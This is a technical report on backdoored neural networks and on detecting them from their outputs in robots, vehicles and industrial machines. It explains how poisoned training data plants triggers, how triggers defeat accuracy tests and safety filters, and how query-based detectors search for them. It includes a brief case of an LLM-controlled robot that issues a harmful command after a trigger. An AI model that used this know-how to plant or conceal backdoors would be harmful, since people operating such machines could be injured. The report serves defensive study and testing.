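# Detecting backdoored neural networks from their outputs in safety-critical cyber-physical systems

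## Backdoors in neural networks and what a tester can observe

A backdoor in a neural network, often called a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone put there on purpose. The network gives normal answers to normal inputs, but gives an answer chosen by the attacker when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, object or sequence of events that the attacker knows and the user does not. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are networks that sort an input into one of a fixed list of classes. They are also the easiest networks in which to see what a tester can observe.

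### From input to label

A road-sign classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one or more per pixel, and puts them through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs on a large set of labelled examples are close to the correct ones. Modern networks have millions of weights or more, and no one can tell from them what the network will do with every possible image, so a hidden behaviour can go undetected.

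The last layer produces one raw number z for each class. A function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_c))

where c is the number of classes. Take three classes, "stop", "speed limit" and "warning", with raw numbers 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities come out at 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is the class with the largest probability, here "stop". ("Probability" is a little generous. A network that returns 0.84 need not be right 84% of the time.)

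The label contains much less information than the numbers it is based on. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would also have produced "stop", even though the network would have been close to choosing another class. In this report, "scores" means the numbers for all classes, before or after softmax, and "hard label" means only the class with the highest score.

### The stop sign and the sticker

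The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took an existing network design that finds and classifies objects in photographs, and a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three groups: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Into the training data they mixed copies of images in which a small sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, sat at the bottom of a stop sign, and they labelled those stop signs "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the mixture without changing its design. They did this for three stickers and compared the results with an honestly trained network (all figures in percent):

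| Network | Average accuracy, clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

BadNets also reports a test on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it stuck to it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a trigger added to training images by software can also work as a physical object, but not how reliably it does so.

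Gu and colleagues define a backdoored network by the buyer's test and the attacker's goals. The buyer accepts a network only if it reaches a target accuracy on validation images that the trainer never had. The attacker wants a network that reaches this target but, on any input with the trigger, returns a different label from the one an honest network would return. The backdoored networks in the table all have average accuracies near the honest network's 90.0%. However, the bomb network was twelve points less accurate than the honest network on speed-limit signs, and a buyer who compared the two class by class might have become suspicious. Backdoors don't always cause such a drop. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, a backdoored network had a slightly lower error rate on clean images than the honest one, 0.48% against 0.50%.

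Poisoning, or mixing altered examples into the training data, is one of several ways to plant a backdoor. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) identifies three opportunities for an outside party to do so: supplying data, training a network for someone else, and providing a finished network. An attacker who holds the network can also edit its weights directly. Retraining for a new task doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US traffic sign network on clean images of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the old trigger. In a retrained network that had never been backdoored, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

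### The trigger as a formula

Researchers who need thousands of different backdoors for an experiment describe the trigger with a formula. The version in Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, is

x' = (1 − m)x + m((1 − a)t + a x)

Here x is the original input and x' is the triggered one. The mask m is 1 at the positions the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and a is its transparency. The formula applies to each pixel separately. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For example, suppose a dark pixel has x = 0.2 where the pattern is white (t = 1).

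- Outside the mask, m = 0 and the pixel keeps its value of 0.2.
- Under an opaque sticker, m = 1 and a = 0, and the pixel becomes 1.
- Under a faint overlay, m = 1 and a = 0.9, and the pixel becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

Inside the mask, each pixel moves a fraction 1 − a of the way from its own value to the pattern's. A small mask with a = 0 gives the BadNets sticker. A mask that covers the whole image, with a high value of a (0.8 to 0.95 in the experiments of Xu and colleagues), gives a faint "blended" trigger. The same formula works for sound, where the mask selects a stretch of time.

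A fixed pattern t cannot represent every trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe triggers that tint a whole image sepia, which changes each pixel according to its own colour. They also used triggers that work only in one colour or only at one place on the object. But Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers most often tested against stickers and blends, two attacks from 2017. A published detection rate is therefore quite likely to have been measured on old and fairly visible triggers.

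### What the trigger does to the answer

In a single-target backdoor, any input with the trigger gets one label of the attacker's choice, whatever it would otherwise have got. In an all-to-all backdoor the trigger shifts every class to another one. Gu and colleagues built an all-to-all backdoor for digits, in which a single bright pixel in the corner turned each digit into the next one up, and it worked on more than 99% of triggered images. (They use "single target" more narrowly than most later authors, for a trigger that turns one class into one other, as with stop signs and speed limits. Reese and colleagues call a trigger that works only on a particular class "class-conditional".)

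The type of backdoor matters to a tester because a single-target backdoor creates a short path from every class to the same label, and some detectors search for that path. An all-to-all backdoor has no favoured label, and a class-conditional one reacts only when the trigger appears with a particular kind of object.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the network gets right. Attack success rate, as Abad and colleagues define it, is the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor. For the yellow square, clean accuracy is 89.3% and attack success rate is 90.3%. An attack success rate needs a baseline, because a sticker can also cause errors in a network without a backdoor. In a variant where the trigger produced a random wrong label, putting the yellow square on the signs lowered accuracy from 90.0%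 to 82.0% in the network without a backdoor and from 86.4% to 1.3% in the backdoored one. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the errors, but not all of them.

### Why test accuracy is no help

Measuring a network's accuracy on held-out examples, a buyer's natural check, is almost useless for detecting backdoors. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose 10% of a supplier's networks have a backdoor, and 95% of both clean and backdoored networks pass the accuracy test. Among the networks that pass, 10% still have a backdoor. The test catches clumsy attackers but not competent ones, who train their networks to pass it.

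According to the documentation of TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, a trigger has to be rare in normal operation so that neither test data nor everyday use sets it off. More ordinary test data therefore won't help. Testers can try every possible trigger only when the triggers are very small. In a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, a single bright pixel has 784 possible positions, which a tester could check one by one. But even in an image this small, a 5-by-5 patch of black and white pixels has about 33.5 million patterns and 576 positions, or some 19 billion combinations.

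Poor accuracy is equally hard to interpret, because a network that always confuses two classes looks much like one with a backdoor between them. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout the TrojAI programme, often because a detector had picked up plain misclassification. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a network that nobody tampered with, also cause confusion, since a patch found this way can have the same visible effect as a trigger. To keep these cases apart, the programme's test teams trained their networks to high accuracy and hardened them against adversarial examples, but the competing teams still had to write filters against false positives.

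### How much the tester can see

A tester who has the weights can compute everything the network computes, including the gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly. This is usually called white-box access, but definitions vary. Abad and colleagues reserve the term for someone who also has the training data, and would call access to the weights without the data "gray-box".

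Without the weights, a tester can only send inputs and record outputs. *ArcGen* (2025), which concerns detection across different network designs, assumes that the tester receives a probability for every class but no weights, out of respect for the provider's intellectual property. *STEP* (2026), on backdoors in audio models, assumes that the tester receives only the predicted label and calls this standard for most real-world prediction services. Both settings can be called "black-box", so a claim that a detector works on black boxes doesn't specify which outputs it needs. Ten queries to a ten-class network yield a hundred numbers if the tester receives scores, but only ten labels, or at most about 33 bits of information, if it returns just the predicted class.

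A tester may be able to observe even less in a finished device. For example, someone testing a car from the outside holds up a sign and watches whether the car slows down. Other software between the classifier and the brakes may combine many camera frames with data from other sensors, so one wrong label may not change the car's motion. Unusual braking may also have causes unrelated to the classifier.

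A tester who sees only a network's outputs may still have some clean data. Abad and colleagues treat a trusted set of clean examples as a standard assumption, and Xu and colleagues gave their tester a clean set equal to 2% of the original training data. That is enough to train small networks for comparison, which is the basis of MNTD, the detector Xu and colleagues introduced.

### Checking a model, an input or a training set

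Xu and colleagues group detection methods by what the defender examines. Dataset-level detection looks for poisoned examples in the training data, so it requires access to that data and cannot detect a backdoor inserted by changing the weights directly. Input-level detection checks whether each incoming image triggers a backdoor, and must run for as long as the system is in use. Model-level detection determines whether the network as a whole has a backdoor before anyone relies on it.

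Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI concentrated on whole models because many organisations get their networks from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. Xu and colleagues prefer the model level partly because it takes less work, since a user can deploy a network that has passed without checking it again. But if that single inspection misses a backdoor, the network stays in service, whereas an input-level check could still catch the backdoor when the trigger appears. From here on, "detector" on its own means a model-level detector.

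### Scoring a detector

Most detectors return a number for each network, a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a network counts as backdoored. The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored networks that the detector flags at that threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean networks that it flags. Suppose a detector examines five networks, A to E, of which A and C have backdoors, and returns these scores:

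| Network | Truth | Suspicion score | True-positive rate with threshold here | False-positive rate with threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | backdoored | 0.92 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | clean | 0.71 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | backdoored | 0.64 | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | clean | 0.35 | 1 | 2/3 |
| E | clean | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

Each row gives the rates when the detector flags that network and all those above it. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve connects these points and the origin, where nothing is flagged, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical. The area under the curve is called the AUC. Here the curve's height is 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the AUC is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

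Counting pairs gives the same number. Two backdoored and three clean networks make six pairs, and the backdoored network has the higher score in five of them, all except C against B. AUC is thus the chance that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half, so a detector that guesses gets 0.5 on average.

According to Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. Teams whose detectors were often right then spent their time adjusting and clipping probabilities to avoid the penalty, and the programme switched to AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. However, AUC does not set a threshold. In the example, a tester who can accept no false alarms has to set the threshold above B's score, and the detector then misses one of the two backdoored networks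 despite its AUC of 0.83.

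## Why hidden triggers matter in vehicles, robots and industrial systems

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, a warehouse robot or a production line, software reads sensors and controls physical equipment. If that software includes a backdoored network, the equipment will act on the attacker's chosen output when the trigger appears. Clean accuracy and attack success rate count each output separately and weight them all equally. These metrics are less suitable for a moving machine, because one wrong command changes the input for the next, and a single wrong command may be enough to break something.

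### How an error feeds back

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, write the control loop of a robot arm as two equations:

a_t = π(I_t, T, s_t)

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)

At each time step, the neural network controlling a robot arm receives a camera image, a written instruction and the arm's joint positions, and returns a motor command. That command and the current state of the arm and its surroundings determine the next state, which feeds back into the network. An image classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

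Feedback normally corrects small errors. If a robot drifts left, the network controlling it receives input showing the drift and steers it back to the right. But a backdoor in that network can suppress the correction for as long as the trigger lasts. By the time the trigger is gone, the machine may be in a position that was rare in training, where the network's commands are less reliable even without the trigger.

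Errors also spread from one component to another. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. *BadDreamer* (2026) gives an example from driving. One network predicts the next frames of the road video, and a second uses the prediction to plan the car's path. When the trigger, a delivery rider in yellow, is on the road, the first network predicts a clear road, and the second plans a path as if the rider were not there. The second network has no backdoor, so testing it alone would not reveal the one in the first.

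Even a brief trigger can cause a collision, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second. Software can discard a wrong label afterwards, but it cannot undo a collision that the label has caused.

### From trigger to wheel speed to position

*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) simulates a two-wheeled robot that monitors stock in a shop and returns to a charging station. Its controller takes five numbers (two for position, one for heading, two for the destination) and outputs a speed for each wheel every 0.2 seconds. The backdoor multiplies both speeds by a factor that is close to 1 almost everywhere on the floor. Inside a 20-centimetre square around the charger, the factor falls to about 0 in one version and jumps to 10 in the other.

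When the robot is 9 cm from the charger and facing it, the rule that the controller imitates sets the forward speed, in centimetres per second, to 0.2 times the remaining distance. The robot should therefore move at 1.8 cm per second and advance 0.36 cm before the next command. With m = 0 it doesn't move, and with m = 10 it advances 3.6 cm. The trigger is the robot's own position, so nobody has to hold up a sign or attach a sticker.

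In the stopping version, feedback keeps the trigger active. The robot has not moved, so its next input still lies inside the square and m stays near 0. In the simulated run, the robot came to rest at (342, 346), about 9 cm short of the charger at (350, 350). Shop staff would see a docking fault and, before long, a flat battery.

Younesi and colleagues measure how selective the backdoor is by averaging the distance of m from 1, where 0 means no departure and 1 a full one. For the stopping version, the average was 0.901 inside the square and 0.011 outside it. For the accelerating version, it was 0.925 inside and 0.034 outside. These figures come from one run of each version, so they don't show how often the attack would work. The accelerating run shows a jump in wheel speed, and the danger of a collision is inferred from that jump.

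Younesi and colleagues argue that routine testing would miss so narrow a trigger, but that is true only if the tests never include a trip to this charger, since a single trip sets the backdoor off. Their stronger argument is that a failure like this looks like a sensor fault or a freak accident, so people may recognise it as an attack only after the damage, if at all.

### Why the operator may have only the outputs

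A company that uses such a machine often can't inspect its networks. A carmaker may buy a camera unit as a sealed component, with the network already on the chip and a data connection that carries only the results. A robot may send its images to the vendor's server and get waypoints back. The vendor may also treat the weights as a trade secret. As Younesi and colleagues point out, robots also depend on pre-trained models, complex supply chains and remote updates, and an update can replace a network that the operator has already tested.

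An inspector who has the weights could still miss a backdoor. In the shop robot, the factor m comes from a second, smaller network that runs beside the main controller, so an inspector with only the main controller's weights would find no backdoor. The wheel commands, however, contain the combined effect of both networks.

Even sending queries can be difficult, because the inputs come from sensors. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that steers using a camera and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. They note that an attacker can place an object in front of the camera but can't set the LiDAR readings, which change with every route. A tester who can't access the finished robot's internal connections faces the same restriction. With that access, on a test bench, the tester can feed in any numbers, including an image of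 an open corridor combined with the distances of a cluttered room. But the robot will never receive that combination in use, so its response is hard to interpret.

Physical queries are also slow. A classifier on an ordinary computer can process a million small images in minutes. The robot arm in Guo and colleagues' experiments has six joints, so ten settings for each joint make a million starting poses. At 30 seconds per attempt, the length of their recorded demonstrations, a tester would need 347 days to try them all.

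### Evidence from physical machines

Until recently nearly all the evidence on backdoors in robot control came from simulation. In 2025 and 2026 several groups tested them on hardware.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, used two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, to sort screws and pack small parts. The triggers were common workshop objects near the edge of the overhead camera's view. When a trigger was present, the arm picked up a part and dropped it during the lift. The drop required no forbidden motion, so a safety filter that checks only positions, speeds and forces could miss it. Such a filter could also miss an arm smoothly inserting a battery the wrong way round.

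Guo and colleagues used an SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm, controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into motor commands. Their trigger was a slightly unusual starting pose, which a maintenance technician could set. The arm then failed at its task, for instance by missing the cup it was supposed to put a block in. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports a more ambitious attack on a Franka arm, in which the trigger was meant to make the arm perform a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, such as picking up a piece of fried chicken and putting it in the rubbish. Huang and colleagues used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. A printed patch on the floor made it turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight on towards an obstacle.

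| Study | Machine | Trials | Task success, no trigger | Trigger had the intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | FANUC, sorting | 10 per condition | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| | FANUC, packing | 10 per condition | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| | xArm 6, sorting | 10 per condition | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| | xArm 6, packing | 10 per condition | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Guo and colleagues | SO-101, five tasks, five models | 100 per task | 78.6–97.1% | 89.5–98.3% |
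| *AttackVLA* | Franka arm | 200 | 60% | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | TurtleBot3 | Repeated runs, random starting directions | 89.1% | 83.5% |

The trigger worked in all ten trials on the xArm, but ten trials are few. A trigger that worked only 74% of the time would still succeed every time in about one of every twenty sets of ten trials. Guo and colleagues' percentages come from more trials, but it isn't clear how many were used for each, because a figure such as 98.3% can't come from a single set of 100.

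The figures in the last column also measure different things. Guo and colleagues count any failure of the task as a success for the attacker, and their backdoored models failed in 3% to 21% of attempts without a trigger. Their comparison omits the failure rate of a clean model started from the same odd pose, so the pose itself may cause some of the effect. *AttackVLA* reports a lower rate, 50%, partly because it counts only the attacker's exact sequence as a success.

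Attacks with visible triggers generally succeed less often in physical tests than in simulation. *AttackVLA* reports this for its own attacks. Two older attacks with visible triggers, tested by Guo and colleagues, worked in 80% to 89% of cases on three groups of simulated tasks but in only 36% to 76% on the real arm. On the TurtleBot3, three older attacks succeeded in 21.3% to 57.0% of cases. Changes in light, viewing angle and readings from the other sensors weaken a visible trigger. Using the starting pose as the trigger avoided this problem on the real arm, probably because lighting doesn't affect joint-angle readings. A published success rate from simulation may therefore be too high for a sticker, and a poor guide to a trigger in the machine's own measurements.

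Other physical evidence is more limited. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. One agent drove a TurtleBot2 through an intersection, and another controlled a Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table. In simulation, averaged over 100 runs and five training repetitions, the trigger produced the attacker's command 92.3% and 93.2% of the time. Without a trigger, the agents' average scores were about 5% and 11% below those of clean agents. On the real machines, the TurtleBot2 accelerated into another robot, and the Fetch turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball, but these demonstrations did not measure a success rate.

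*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes tests in four real driving scenes, with a traffic cone as the trigger. The tests show that a backdoored lane detector can fail outside the laboratory, but not how a car relying on it would have behaved.

### Triggers that unfold over time

Some newer triggers consist of events in a certain order, so no single image can contain the whole trigger the way it can contain a sticker.

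Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the movements of other cars. In one of their triggers two cars pass the victim's car at the same time, one on each side. They describe such events in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. In simplified form, the condition is

F[a₁, b₁](car 1 is in region R₁) ∧ F[a₂, b₂](car 2 is in region R₂)

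where F[a, b] means "at some moment between times a and b" and ∧ means "and". Both cars have to reach their regions within their time windows. Neither has to do anything that looks odd.

The experiments ran in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 100 runs per condition. The agent received its heading, its speed and LiDAR-based information about its surroundings, and returned steering and throttle. The trigger, one of three patterns of movement by other cars, made the agent turn left abruptly. On the easiest roads, the backdoored agents always reached their destination without a trigger. With one, they failed in 100% of runs for two of the patterns and 90% for the third. On the hardest roads, the most intricate pattern, in which one car brakes while another overtakes, raised the failure rate from 21% to 56%.

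The backdoor did not always work. One agent, which had learned by imitating recorded driving, failed on the hardest roads in 35% of runs without the trigger and 31% with it. When the backdoor did work, it could be very specific to its trigger. Similar movements, such as one car passing instead of two, led to failure in no more than 13% of runs, so a tester who tried one car at a time would probably have approved the agent.

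A robot's own past movements can also serve as a trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Michigan Technological University Researchers Demonstrate History-Based Backdoor Attacks on LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a robot controlled by a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. The trigger is a rare sequence of the robot's own moves, such as turning clockwise, strafing right and then strafing left, so it does not appear in camera images. After this sequence, the model abandons its task and issues a harmful command.

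In Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026), in *STEPTRIGGER*, the trigger is the feel of the ground. They simulated a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in a room with a blue cylinder that stood for a person. When the robot walked over a dense patch of small stones, the forces on its feet set off the backdoor, and the planning network chose a destination near the cylinder. Their main test used 240 recorded situations and looked only at the planner's answers:

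- In 79 of 80 ordinary situations the planner behaved normally.
- In 74 of 80 situations with some other rough contact, such as a collision with a wall, it also behaved normally.
- In 61 of 80 situations on the stones, it chose the attacker's destination.

They ran the whole simulated robot as well, and it did walk towards the cylinder, but they report no success rate for those runs.

The planner has several chances to react while the robot crosses the stones, so the backdoor is more likely to activate at least once during a crossing than in a single situation. If there were three independent chances, an activation rate of 61 in 80 would give the attacker a 99% chance of at least one activation. The true figure is probably lower because the chances aren't independent. Repeated contact could also expose the backdoor by accident during a long test on rough ground. Six of the 80 other rough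 contacts set it off, and at that rate ten independent bumps would have a better than even chance of revealing the behaviour.

### No confirmed incident so far

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoored neural network causing a vehicle, robot or industrial machine to do harm outside an experiment. People have taken over robots through ordinary security flaws, without a hidden trigger. According to the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), the security researcher Andreas Makris used such flaws to control robot mowers in the United States from Germany and nearly ran over an editor of The Verge with one.

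There may be no known incidents because attackers have easier methods, as the mower case suggests. People might also fail to recognise a backdoor that did activate, since the stalled shop robot looks much like a broken one. The absence of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it would be stronger evidence if investigators routinely looked for them. For now, the case for testing rests on what researchers have shown to be possible, mostly on small, slow machines. The TurtleBot3 that Huang and colleagues used, for example, had a top speed of 0.22 metres per second.

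### What a test has to cover

A tester can send an image classifier unrelated pictures, but has to send sequences to a controller that has a memory or takes its history as input. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. If a robot has six possible moves, there are 216 sequences of three moves, and the shortest single run containing them all would take under four minutes at one move per second. There are about 60 million sequences of ten moves, and the shortest run containing them all would take nearly two years. A controller with no memory and no history in its input is easier to test, because past events such as other cars' movements can affect it only through its current measurements.

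The test also has to vary several sensors together. Huang and colleagues found that the same patch can work or fail depending on the accompanying LiDAR readings, so a tester who changes only the image could miss a working trigger. For the Go1, the inputs must also include foot pressure, which many engineers would consider a walking-controller issue rather than a security one.

Continuous outputs are also difficult to check because a steering angle or wheel speed has no correct label, and two controllers without backdoors will rarely return exactly the same number. Younesi and colleagues' network had a cumulative tracking error of 57.84 even before they added the backdoor, against 54.82 for the rule it was trained to imitate. The tester therefore has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Rathbun and colleagues counted the attack as successful when every component of the command was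 within 0.2 of the attacker's target. That threshold suits large, sudden actions, but small deviations can also matter if they last. A car at 50 km/h whose heading is off by one degree drifts sideways by about a metre in four seconds.

Finally, the test has to reach rare states. The shop robot's trigger square covers 0.25% of a 4-by-4-metre floor. A tester choosing positions at random would need to try about 1,200 for a 95% chance of hitting it. If the backdoor also required the robot to face within a ten-degree range, the number would rise to about 43,000. It makes more sense to start with the places and conditions the machine will encounter in service, including the charger, the pose in which a technician leaves the arm, and rough ground. An attacker who wants the backdoor to activate in use has to choose a trigger that can occur there or introduce one themselves.

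## Choosing an output-only test

A tester can't try every possible trigger, but can check for a backdoor in two ways without knowing the trigger that activates it. The first is to search for the trigger, using the network's output for each guess to improve the next one. The second is to look for side effects of the backdoor in the network's outputs for other inputs, such as clean images or altered copies of an incoming image.

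A successful trigger search produces evidence that anyone can check by pasting the recovered patch onto new images and counting how many get the same new label. A side effect is only a number that looks unusual compared with those from clean networks, and it may have a harmless cause. But a side effect can reveal a backdoor whose trigger the tester would never have thought of, while a search covers only the kinds of trigger its designers anticipated.

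### Searching for the smallest patch

Most searches build on an idea in *Neural Cleanse*, published in 2019. In a clean network, turning pictures of many different things into "stop sign" normally takes a large change to each picture. In a network with a sticker backdoor, one small patch is enough for nearly all of them. So the tester looks for the smallest patch that pushes clean images into a given class, repeats this for every class, and checks whether one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest. For a class c, the search is

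minimise over m and p: Σ ℓ(c, f(x with pattern p under mask m)) + λ|m|

The sum runs over the clean images x. The loss ℓ is large when the network f gives class c a low probability, |m| is the number of pixels in the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation to decide what counts as "far smaller". Suppose the smallest patches for five classes cover 80, 85, 90, 95 and 12 pixels. The median is 85, the distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 73, and the median of those distances is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation, gives 7.4. In units of 7.4 pixels, the 12-pixel class is then 9.8 units from the median and the 95-pixel class is only 1.3.

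Neural Cleanse is a white-box method because it solves its minimisation problem with gradients. People sometimes call it output-based because it needs no poisoned training data and evaluates a network by how its outputs change.

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) can also be mistaken for an output-only test, because its subtitle uses the term "black-box". The method trains a second network to generate candidate triggers, then looks for a class that stands out. It doesn't need clean data, but as *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) points out, training the generator requires the suspect network's parameters, so a tester who has only outputs can't use it.

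### Replacing gradients with queries

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, solved the Neural Cleanse problem with queries alone. Their method, B3D, needs the probability of every class. It stores, for each pixel, a probability that the pixel belongs to the mask, along with an average value for the pattern there. For each class it repeats these steps:

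1. Draw 50 masks at random from the current probabilities, paste the pattern through each one onto a batch of clean images, and query the network.
2. Compute the loss for each mask, which is low if the mask is small and the images moved to class c.
3. Raise the probabilities of pixels that appeared mostly in low-loss masks, and lower the others.
4. Adjust the pattern in a similar way, using 50 random variations of it.

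Step 3 estimates the gradient as

(1/k) Σ F(m_j) · 2(m_j − g)

where k is the number of masks, F(m_j) is the loss with mask j, and g holds the current probabilities. Take one pixel with g = 0.5 and just two masks. The mask that includes the pixel has a loss of 1, and the mask that leaves it out has a loss of 3. The estimate is ½(1 × 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 × (−0.5)) = −1. Minimising means moving against the gradient, so the pixel becomes more likely to be in the mask.

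B3D classified 97.5% of networks correctly on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 100% on German traffic signs and 96% on ImageNet. Neural Cleanse, which uses the network's gradients, got 95%, 100% and 96%. B3D therefore matched or beat it in these tests without gradients, but it needed many queries. Each round takes 100 queries for every image in the batch, so 1,000 rounds with 32 images, for example, would take 3.2 million queries per class. This is manageable for a network on a computer but not for a robot that has to look at each patch through its camera.

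A tester without clean images can use synthetic ones. Dong and colleagues started from random images and altered each until the network put it in a chosen class, so that every class had the same number of images. Without this balancing, the network might put most random images in one class, which would then seem to need almost no patch whether or not it had a backdoor. The synthetic version did as well as the original on the first two datasets and reached 95.5% on ImageNet.

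### Searching with labels alone

Hard labels make the search much more difficult, because almost any small change to a picture of a dog leaves the label at "dog" and the tester learns nothing. Guo, Li and Liu's method, AEVA, avoids this by testing images close to the point where the label changes. It uses 40 clean images per class. To examine one class, it takes images from the other classes and shifts each towards images of the examined class until its label is about to flip. Tiny random changes then tip the label one way or the other, and 200 of them give an estimate of which pixels matter. AEVA uses these estimates to compute a small total change that puts the image in the examined class.

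In a clean network that change is spread across the image, but in a backdoored one it tends to concentrate where the trigger would go. Guo, Li and Liu proved this for simple linear models with many poisoned examples and then observed it in deep networks. AEVA measures the largest share of the change that falls on any one pixel, called the adversarial peak. About 47% of the single-image peaks for backdoored classes were within the range for clean ones, so AEVA takes the highest peak over several images. If the images behave independently, the chance that six peaks for a backdoored class all fall within the clean range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. AEVA counts a class as backdoored if its highest peak lies more than four units from the median, on the scale described above.

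On three image datasets, AEVA identified both the backdoored network and its target class in 91.7%, 96.7% and 96.7% of cases. It wrongly flagged 4.6%, 2.5% and 0.8% of clean networks. AEVA also needs many queries. With ten classes, there are 90 pairs of an examined class and a source class, each with 40 images. One round of gradient estimates uses 200 queries per image, or 720,000 in total.

AEVA has two known limitations. On 64 by 64 pixel images, its accuracy was at least 71.7% for triggers smaller than 14 by 14 pixels (about 5% of the image), but it could not identify the target class for larger triggers. It also worked only when fewer than three of ten classes were targets, because a class can't stand out from the median if many others look the same. It should therefore miss an all-to-all backdoor, in which every class is a target.

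Guo, Li and Liu reply that large triggers and many targets make an attack conspicuous and therefore impractical. This is a fair point about stickers on photographs, but it is weaker for machines in the physical world, where a trigger can be something as large and ordinary as a delivery rider wearing yellow.

Later work has tried to make the search faster or broader. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, try far fewer patterns by using the fact that a sticker's pixels lie next to each other. They also look for triggers that apply a filter to the whole image. *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes to a candidate trigger, keeps the improvements, and occasionally accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. It is meant for testers with little data and a single network to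 examine, and it returns the suspected trigger and target label with a success rate.

### Altering an input and watching the answer

Input-level detectors have an easier task because, in an attack, the input already contains the trigger. They alter the input in several ways and check whether the network responds oddly.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mixes each incoming image with random clean ones. If a stop sign is blended with a dog, then with a boat, the network's prediction should change and its confidence should fall. If the image contains a strong trigger, the prediction stays on the attacker's label whatever else is in the blend. STRIP measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.56 bits, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have 0.16 bits. An average close to zero over many blends is suspicious.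 STRIP needs the network's probability scores and a supply of clean inputs to mix in, and it assumes that the trigger works on any input and survives the mixing.

SCALE-UP needs only the model's predicted labels. It multiplies the pixel values, or the loudness of a recording, by several factors and flags inputs whose label rarely changes. TeCo compares the labels under different types and strengths of corruption. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes titration analysis, a related test of the whole model. This test adds increasing amounts of noise to the inputs and compares the responses of networks with and without backdoors.

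*STEP* reports a direct comparison of these detectors on a network that recognises speakers by voice, with seven kinds of trigger. The figures are AUCs for telling triggered recordings from clean ones:

| Input-level detector | Added sine tone | Changed emotional tone | Room echo | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
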